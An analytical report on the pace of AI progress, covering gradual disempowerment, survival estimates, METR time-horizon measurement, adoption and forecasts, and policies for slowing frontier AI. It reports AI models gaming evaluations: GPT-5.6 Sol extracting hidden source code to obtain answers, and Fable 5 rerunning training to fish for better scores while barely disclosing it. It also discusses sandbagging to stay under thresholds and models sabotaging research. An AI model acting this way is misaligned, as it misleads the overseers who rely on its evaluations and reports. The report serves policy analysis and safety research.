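A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate the careful companies, and expect similar pressure on states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces. It argues that commanders will choose AI over human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper, and that operations will then become too complex for people to supervise. As a remedy, the paper suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

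Davidson doubts that competitive pressure would be strong enough to disempower leaders. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate companies, and leaders have strong reasons to avoid competition that would remove them from power. Competition may push owners to let AI run their businesses unsupervised without pushing them to give up the profits. If researchers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers could also warn leaders that they were heading for disaster.

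One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that leaders might see the danger and carry on anyway. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then feel pressure to accept similar deals. Countries that wanted to hold back would also have to agree on how to share the benefits, and there is no obviously fair way to do that. This is a good reply because it holds even if nobody is fooled. Some executives who warn about AI today keep building it for much the same reason.

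### How a loss in one area weakens people in another

If people could no longer earn a living from work, a government could tax AI companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make the state responsible for supporting people. Citizens would lose the bargaining power they get from funding the government, and the government would have more power over them because they lived on its payments. Companies that profited from replacing people could also spend some of their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

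Davidson asks why the three systems, which serve people fairly well to begin with, wouldn't keep one another healthy instead. People with money would pay for films, news and companionship that were good for them, and others would copy those who were visibly doing well. To avoid permanent dependence on the state, he also proposes that the government give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return.

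Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change what consumers will pay for. Having money gives people only limited protection against this influence. He notes that anonymous posters in India and Pakistan, many with hardly any income, already influence political discussion among much richer Americans.

Davidson's investment scheme seems a good answer to the problem of shifted burdens, as long as the state keeps protecting the investments. But voters would need to get the scheme adopted while the economy still depended on their work, because afterwards they would have less bargaining power.

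### Whether aligned AI could represent people

Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests and keep up with fast-moving institutions. Davidson goes further and thinks that failing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI served the state as an institution, politicians might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Davidson replies that officials could see the first problem coming and change the AI's goals. An AI delegate for every citizen might avoid both outcomes, but each delegate would need some power of its own, because one that could only argue would have no more leverage than the unemployed person it represented.

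*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes and formal authority while real power moves to automated processes. Kulveit compares this to the British monarchy, where the government still does many things in the king's name that he does not decide. Another commenter points out that the monarchy lost its power partly through force. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. The comparison therefore fits a violent takeover better than a gradual loss of power.

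### Whether people could take power back

Strikes lose their force when nobody needs the strikers' labor, and a state with advanced AI might be able to stop protests before they began. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that people who delegate decisions get worse at making them, which makes it harder to challenge the system later. The experiments on deskilling show people doing worse at particular tasks without AI, but they don't show that a whole society would lose the ability to govern itself.

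Davidson thinks a slow danger is easier to handle because people can study it as it unfolds and use AI to help them respond. If everyone were losing power, nearly everyone would want to stop it. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work until the problem begins to appear.

The early stage of this loss might look like success. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while AI makes a growing share of the decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Voters would have little reason to revolt while they were growing richer, and might no longer be able to once they were struggling. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could plausibly end in human extinction.

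Davidson tried to write the strongest version of the argument he could. In it, companies sell AI that flatters its users instead of telling them the truth, and people adopt beliefs that justify giving AI ever more resources. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

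Based on the arguments so far, gradual disempowerment would more plausibly shift influence from most people to a small group of owners and officials than take it from humanity altogether. Those owners and officials would have the means and motive to protect themselves, at least while they understood what was happening.

### From hazard to harm

Engineers often analyse an accident as a chain from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this method to six dangers from AI, including gradual and sudden loss of control.

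| | Gradual loss of control | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI with general capabilities | Superintelligent AI |
| Event | AI displaces human labour | AI makes biological weapons and builds drones |
| Consequence | People lose their autonomy | Human extinction |
| Best place to intervene | After the hazard exists | Before the hazard exists |
| Historical comparison | The stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010 | The military coup in Chile in 1973 |

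In the gradual case, capable AI becomes widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Intervening before the hazard exists is hard because people want capable AI for good reasons. Chin therefore looks at later steps, at how society integrates AI and whether people without jobs still have enough to live on. They could have enough if Davidson is right about ownership and taxes. Chin gives no probability for any step.

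The Flash Crash shows how a gradual change can make a sudden failure possible. Traders automated their work over years, and then one large order and the algorithms that reacted to it cut the value of shares by almost $1 trillion in minutes. But prices rebounded within half an hour, so the crash is not a precedent for an irreversible loss.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken a society's economic and political structures until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Mass unemployment would be one of several weaknesses here, and the final shock might be a war or a cyberattack that a stronger society would have survived.

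### Which danger a slower pace would reduce

Slowing frontier AI development would help most clearly against sudden loss of control, because people would have to put defences in place before a dangerous system existed. Chin suggests halting development when models get close to automating dangerous amounts of AI research, which is also where Amodei wants to slow down. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think states and societies might be able to adapt if superintelligence developed slowly, but warn that an intelligence explosion could bring it much faster. They also expect countries in a race to neglect safety.

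Humans could suddenly lose control of AI while most people still had jobs, so a government that waited for unemployment to rise before acting might get no warning.

Gradual disempowerment depends more on adoption, because people lose influence when institutions start using AI in their place. Slower frontier AI development would delay AI good enough to replace judges, generals and senior managers, but it would not change the reasons for replacing them. If governments did nothing with five extra years, companies would face the same competition at the end. A very slow change might even be harder to resist, because no single year would look alarming.

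People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI often disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and describe current AI in much the same way, but they differ on both of these questions.

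### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the danger by asking how humanity could escape it. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, because the science is too hard.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
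- **Oversight:** some powerful AI does have such goals, but people reliably detect it and switch it off.

Humanity needs only one of these to work. The chance that it does not survive is therefore

P = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄,

where each f is the chance that one possibility fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%. It is like tossing four coins and needing at least one head.

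Cappelen and colleagues chose the 50% figures as an illustration, and other guesses give very different results. The risk is 0.01% if each possibility has a 90% chance of working, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance. With chances of 10% for a technical plateau, 20% for a ban, 50% for alignment and 40% for oversight, the risk is 21.6%. The calculation is more useful for showing what someone must believe to consider the risk low. For example, if there is a 20% chance of neither a technical plateau nor a ban, there must be at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works to keep the total risk at or below 5%.

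The estimate covers a few thousand years. Its definition of "not surviving" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives. It does not include a future in which AI holds political power but leaves people largely free in private, so some forms of gradual disempowerment would count as survival. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a broader account by Bales that includes disenfranchisement, in which AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future.

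### How pace changes the estimate

A delay of a few years would hardly affect whether AI reaches a technical plateau, because it doesn't change what is scientifically possible. But it would give countries more time to negotiate a ban and researchers more time to work on alignment. It might also help oversight. Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous periods in which AI gains a new ability before safety methods catch up, and slower progress could make those periods rarer or shorter.

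The table shows some invented examples of what this could do to the 6.25% estimate.

| Effect of a slower pace | Technical plateau fails | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Humanity does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Helps alignment only | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Helps alignment, oversight and a ban | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 3.2% |
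| Helps alignment and oversight but makes a ban less likely | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 4.8% |

Modest improvements to three factors almost halve the risk. The last row allows for the possibility that slower progress would cause fewer accidents and less sudden unemployment, giving the public less reason to demand a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in their reply to Sterri and Skjelbred's plan, are unsure whether slower progress would make a ban less likely, because fast automation would also make society depend on AI sooner, and a ban would then be harder to carry out.

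A temporary slowdown also has to produce lasting improvements in safety. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years would be about 63%. Starting that period two years later would leave the risk almost unchanged, but using those two years to find a permanently safer method could greatly reduce it.

### When multiplying the chances goes wrong

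The formula works only if each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier defences have already failed. Estimating the four chances separately and multiplying them may give a figure that is far too low, because one cause can make several defences fail. An international race, for example, discourages bans and leaves less time for alignment and oversight.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an all-out race. If it happens, a ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each one still fails half the time on average. But once a ban has failed, a race has probably begun, and the chance that alignment fails rises from 50% to 68%. With a technical plateau still at 50%, the total risk is

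0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.13,

or 13%, about twice the original estimate. If an agreement to slow down reduced the chance of a race from 50% to 30%, the total would fall to about 8%. Someone who multiplied the new averages separately would put it at only 2.7%.

The list of possibilities could also be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones, and argues that the estimate is an upper bound because humanity may have ways to survive that the list leaves out. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt they have overestimated the risk by much.

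Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, adds to the risk, because it could happen even if alignment worked and every AI system did what its owner wanted. In the original example, there is an 18.75% chance that powerful AI arrives and either alignment or oversight works. If one in ten of those futures still ended with people losing control of their own lives, the total risk would rise from 6.25% to about 8.1%. If Davidson's guess is right and this outcome is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI, the total would be about 6.9%. A slower pace would reduce this extra risk mainly if people used the time to secure incomes and political rights while employers and governments still needed their work.

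## How the pace of AI and of adaptation can be measured

Keeping AI to a pace society can match requires measuring how fast AI's capabilities improve, how fast people adopt it, and how well people and institutions adjust. Researchers know most about capabilities and least about adjustment, even though adjustment determines whether society is keeping up.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of capability pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, in which an AI system attempts each task six times and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

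p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI has a 50% chance of completing the task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

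AI usually finishes a task much faster than a person would, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours. It also does not mean that an employer can safely hand over every shorter task. If β were 1, the same model would reach 80% success only on tasks of less than seven hours, and 98% only on tasks of about half an hour. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. The people METR times are also new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code might need much less than 27 hours. The horizon also varies by kind of work, and METR found it to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software.

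### Why measurement is getting harder

AI models are improving beyond what existing tests can reliably measure. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the task collection METR enlarged in January 2026 had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection. Longer tasks are expensive to add, since timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

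Models also cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts.

Progress is hardest to measure on work that a computer cannot grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the newest models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Grading such work takes expert time and opinions differ, so METR's Matt Putz expects trends on it to remain hard to establish.

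The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even a reliable doubling time does not mean that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

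### Inventing methods and finishing paid projects

Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where models are easy to train because a computer can check their answers. Recursive self-improvement also requires good research ideas, so Epoch tested those directly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in a paper neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

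Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Newer models had probably been trained on the published method but still failed to match it. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye add that models would have scored far worse a year earlier.

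The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work closer to ordinary employment. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Half of them had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system completed 2.5% of projects acceptably in October 2025, and Fable 5 completed 16.1% in July 2026, according to Xinzhiyuan's Chinese-language article *AI打工大排行* (2026).

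Some of that rise came from the way researchers ran the models. They added another AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 $150 a project, compared with $50 for other models. Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones, so a time horizon would be a poor guide to which freelancers are about to lose work.

Tests on companies' own work also give lower results than METR's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their models complete 80% of the time, which was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Projections from test scores were 33 and 41 times as long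 for the same models. But those projections are not METR's measurements, and some tasks that employees hand to AI may be impossible.

### What happens during an 18-month delay

Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law and bring it into force. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. A horizon of 27 hours would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, which depends on the years and tasks that METR includes.

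| METR estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 18-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 32-fold |
| January 2026, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 73-fold |

A 32-fold rise in the horizon would not cause 32 times the disruption. METR says that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. A programmer who used to correct an AI ten times a day for six minutes each time, and now corrects it five times for 12 minutes each, still spends an hour a day correcting it.

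How much a longer horizon changes a job also depends on the length of the job's tasks. If 90% of an accountant's work already consists of tasks that take less than 27 hours, a longer horizon can add at most the other 10% to what AI can do. Whatever keeps the accountant employed today, such as knowing the clients or being legally responsible for the accounts, has little to do with task length. An engineer whose projects take three months might see little change for the first year and a great deal in the following six months. Disruption could therefore grow much more slowly than the horizon for years and then faster than it in particular occupations.

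The legislature would still face a difficulty, because it would have studied models that could do about three days' work and passed a law that applied to models that could do several months' work.

### Who uses AI, and for how much of their work

Business surveys collect answers from a sample of firms about whether they use AI, while usage data come from AI companies' records of what customers do. The two can give very different impressions of adoption, and so can different ways of reporting the same survey.

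A hypothetical country has 900 firms with 10 workers each and 100 firms with 500 each. If 10% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones use AI, then 15% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 52% of all workers. If a fifth of their staff use AI, about 10% of all workers use it. If those people use it for a twentieth of their working time, AI is used in about 0.5% of all working hours. All four percentages are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as the adoption rate.

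Surveys can cover the whole economy, but a manager may not know what employees do with a chatbot. A firm where one person drafts emails with AI would also give the same answer to a yes-or-no question as an insurer that has automated its claims department. AI companies' usage records show which tasks people use AI for and whether they hand them over completely, a distinction that seems to matter for young workers' jobs. However, each company has records only of its own customers, may be unable to tell homework from paid work, and has no record of models that people download and run on their own computers.

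Linking data on AI use with data on paid work would be more useful than either alone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients pay freelancers for. It found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Upwork has records of real transactions, which few surveys can match. But both companies profit from AI, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the same records.

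### How fast people and rules adjust

A government could track adjustment with four measures, most of them based on records that public bodies already keep.

**Time to re-employment.** Statisticians would follow everyone who loses a job in a given quarter and record how many have comparable work, perhaps at 90% or more of their old pay, after six months and after a year. Averaging only the successful searches would be misleading because it leaves out people who never find work. If 60 out of 100 people find a job after ten weeks and the other 40 never do, that average is ten weeks.

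Payroll records can show how many people start a first job in each occupation. They are better evidence than job advertisements, which may never lead to a hire. Comparing the number of these hires with the number of people finishing the relevant training would reveal a shortage of entry-level openings even if nobody had been laid off.

**Retraining waits.** The wait for retraining is roughly the number of people in the queue divided by the number who finish each year. In the earlier example of a million displaced workers, after three years 569,000 were waiting for 100,000 places a year, so the last in line faced a wait of more than five years. Administrators should also count those who give up, because the queue also gets shorter when people abandon it.

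**The time to pass and apply a rule** should be measured from when somebody first documents the problem to when an authority first enforces the rule, because passing a law doesn't by itself protect people. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

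The first three measures test the employment standard for keeping up, and the last tests the rules standard. None shows whether people understand the change well enough to steer it.

### Why forecasts differ by two decades

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate prediction. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

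Different definitions could explain most of this gap. Legg defines Minimal AGI as an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. The institute's milestone requires AI to beat people near the top of their profession in every occupation, so its date depends on the last occupation in which AI does so. If AI overtook the best lawyers, accountants and programmers in 2030 but the best diplomats only in 2050, it would reach the milestone in 2050. By then, most office workers could have been competing with AI for 20 years.

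The institute's dates also leave out the possibility that the milestone isn't reached this century. Someone who puts the chance of that at 20%, and whose median date is 2050 if the milestone is reached this century, sees only a 40% chance of reaching it by 2050. But the panel answered before the rapid progress of the summer and autumn, and might give earlier dates now.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a third milestone in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They define it as the point when an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone concerns only one occupation, so it need not contradict the institute's dates. But anyone who expects automated researchers to set off recursive self-improvement would find it hard to believe that AI would then need another 20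 years to master the remaining jobs. This disagreement is about what follows the milestone, so rewording would not resolve it.

Small changes in assumptions can also shift such forecasts greatly. According to METR's January note, changing one uncertain number about future growth in time horizons could move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050 in the model Lifland's group uses. Governments can use forecasts to decide what to prepare for, but measured results are a better basis for deciding when to act.

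### Thresholds that could trigger action

A capability threshold has to be low enough to leave time for a response. Suppose a regulator wants stricter tests in force before AI can do a month's work (167 hours), and needs six months to introduce them. At the present rate, the horizon would grow 3.2-fold in that time, so the regulator would have to begin when it reaches 53 hours. If the measured horizon might also be 2.3 times too low, the regulator should begin when it reaches 23 hours, which public models have already passed.

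A threshold that cautious would produce false alarms, and the time horizon is a poor choice as the only trigger. A regulator could require different kinds of test to agree, such as a long time horizon together with success at inventing a training method. The speed of progress could also be a trigger by itself. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in its November *Technical primer* that such speed-ups could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks. If the tests couldn't keep up, that would also be a reason to act.

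Thresholds for adjustment don't need to trigger until early signs of harm appear, because governments can still help someone who has been out of work for three months. The right levels are partly a political choice, but they might look like this.

| Measure | Possible threshold | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable work within six months of losing a job | Falls by a tenth for two quarters in a row | Longer income support |
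| Entry-level hiring in exposed occupations | Stays a fifth below hiring elsewhere for a year | Support for first jobs |
| Wait for retraining | More than six months | More places, slower automation in public bodies |
| Time to apply an urgent rule | Longer than the time between major models | Temporary powers for the regulator |

### Who should hold the data

AI companies have the best evidence on their own progress and good reasons to keep it secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants companies to compete to be more open, as OpenAI has begun to do.

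Anthropic has a fair reason not to publish the details, since leaked research methods could make the race faster. That reason would not justify withholding them from a public body bound to secrecy. A government institute with technical staff could hold the companies' records, check them with help from evaluators inside the firms, and publish its conclusions. National statistics offices are better suited to hold the employment data, because they already protect confidential records and can follow individuals over many years. Keeping both sets of data away from the ministry that decides on a slowdown would make it harder to adjust the figures to fit the policy.

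### How firms could game the thresholds

At present, companies want high scores because these attract customers and investors. *How to game the METR plot* explains that the topics of METR's tasks are public and that results on as few as 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI progress in 2025. A company could raise its models' measured time horizon by training them on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

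If a high score triggered restrictions, companies would have a reason to score low. They could submit a weaker version of a model, give it too little computing time, or leave out the extra agent that checks its work. The Remote Labor Index shows how much such choices could affect a score. In response, a regulator could keep its tasks secret, replace them often, and run the tests itself with a generous budget. It could also compare the results with what the company's own staff achieve with the same model.

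Employers could avoid a threshold based on layoffs by not replacing people who retire, and many already seem to be doing something close to this. They could get around one based on job advertisements by advertising junior jobs they never intend to fill, so a threshold should count people hired. Similarly, a training agency can shorten its queue with two-day courses that lead to no job, and a legislature can meet its deadline with a law that nobody enforces. In each case the safest measure is the result that matters, such as whether someone has comparable work a year later, though it takes longer to collect.

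## How the development of frontier AI could be slowed

The employee statement "Pacing the Frontier" argued that no company wants to slow down alone while its competitors continue. Economists model this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes a sensible choice and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A tool for slowing AI therefore has to change what a company gains by racing.

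### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented and cover both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 0 | 2, 2 |

Companies A and B would both rather slow down together, which is worth 6 to each, than race together, which is worth 2 to each. But A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 9 instead of 6 if B slows, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2.

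Penalties can change this. If inspectors catch a racing company with probability q, and the government then imposes a penalty worth F, racing costs qF on average. Slowing is the better choice, whatever the other company does, when

qF > 3,

because 3 is the most a company can gain by racing. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 8, the average cost is 4 and the table becomes:

| | B slows | B races |
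|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | −2, −2 |

Both companies now do better by slowing. If inspectors caught only one cheater in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 30, over three times what the cheater got by racing. A government might not dare to impose that on one of its largest companies, so good inspection matters at least as much as harsh punishment.

Companies can also punish a cheat without a government, by going back to racing. In the first table, a company that cheats gains 3 in every round until the other company notices, and loses 4 in every round after that. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off if there are many more rounds. But if a few months of secret racing could produce a lead that nobody can overcome, as some people expect from recursive self-improvement, there may be no later rounds in which to punish the cheat.

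The numbers also depend on what a company believes about the danger. If racing would probably kill everyone, including the winner, the 9 is far too high and a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Häggström takes this view and supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it. Amodei's position makes more sense if the numbers are like those in the first table.

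### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with almost the same access as its employees. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

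Evaluators do not slow AI development on their own. In the example, they raise q, the chance of detection, but someone else has to impose the penalty. They also currently need the companies' permission for access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the same weakness. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which develops AI under the name xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing" and reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The name is misleading because the Accord also covers today's AI systems. Trump ordered the government that same day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

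On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. Each company must set up an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The companies must monitor certain "critical areas", but *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (IT Home, 2026) reports that nobody has fully defined them.

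Two weeks before the Accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next one

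In his November outline, Amodei calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. The last would let the government block risky training.

The most novel part of Amodei's proposal is the speed limit, a waiting period during which a significantly more capable model would not be allowed to help improve future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models in their research for years, for example to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without any human involvement, and that successor could do the same. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two.

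Anthropic is trying this out with a wait of only 14 days. During the wait, its researchers can go on using the previous model, so the actual delay is shorter than the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays the next model by

w × (1 − 1/s) days,

provided that the wait ends before the next model is ready.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
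|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Häggström's figure of 84 extra days over six generations of models assumes that no progress happens during each 14-day wait, so it is the most those waits could add. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the total would be 42 days. Under Häggström's assumption, the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require would add between 360 and 540 days. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

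He is right that 14 days is far too short to slow AI development. The trial could still be useful as a rehearsal for regulation, because Anthropic will have to work out which uses of a model count as research on future models, and a regulator would face the same question. The trial would be more convincing if outsiders checked Anthropic's answer.

Anthropic's other step delays it more. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 employees to safety work and that Amodei considers the six-week delay to its next model "very substantial". At METR's latest doubling rate, the time horizon of frontier models grows by about 30% in six weeks.

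Soon after the employees' letter, Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a stricter version of the waiting period in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under this proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would greatly delay any opportunity for a new model to sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. The public would also usually get to use a model before it sped up its developer's research, so people outside the company would have some warning of what was coming.

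As the table suggests, waiting periods have the largest effect when AI speeds up research the most. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast can therefore accept a waiting period, since they would expect it to slow development only a little. But auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research, which could be hard when an engineer asks the model to fix a program with several uses.

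### Limits on computing power

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. A government could limit how many chips a company owns or how it uses them. The AI Futures Project prefers to control their use, because idle chips earn no revenue. In its plan, companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. If the government had to act at once, it could raise the customers' share to 100%, effectively pausing training.

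Companies could get around the 70% rule by having a fake customer use their model to produce training data and send it back. They could also train new models on records of how real customers used the old ones. The plan would forbid both, and auditors with inside access would check that the customers were genuine.

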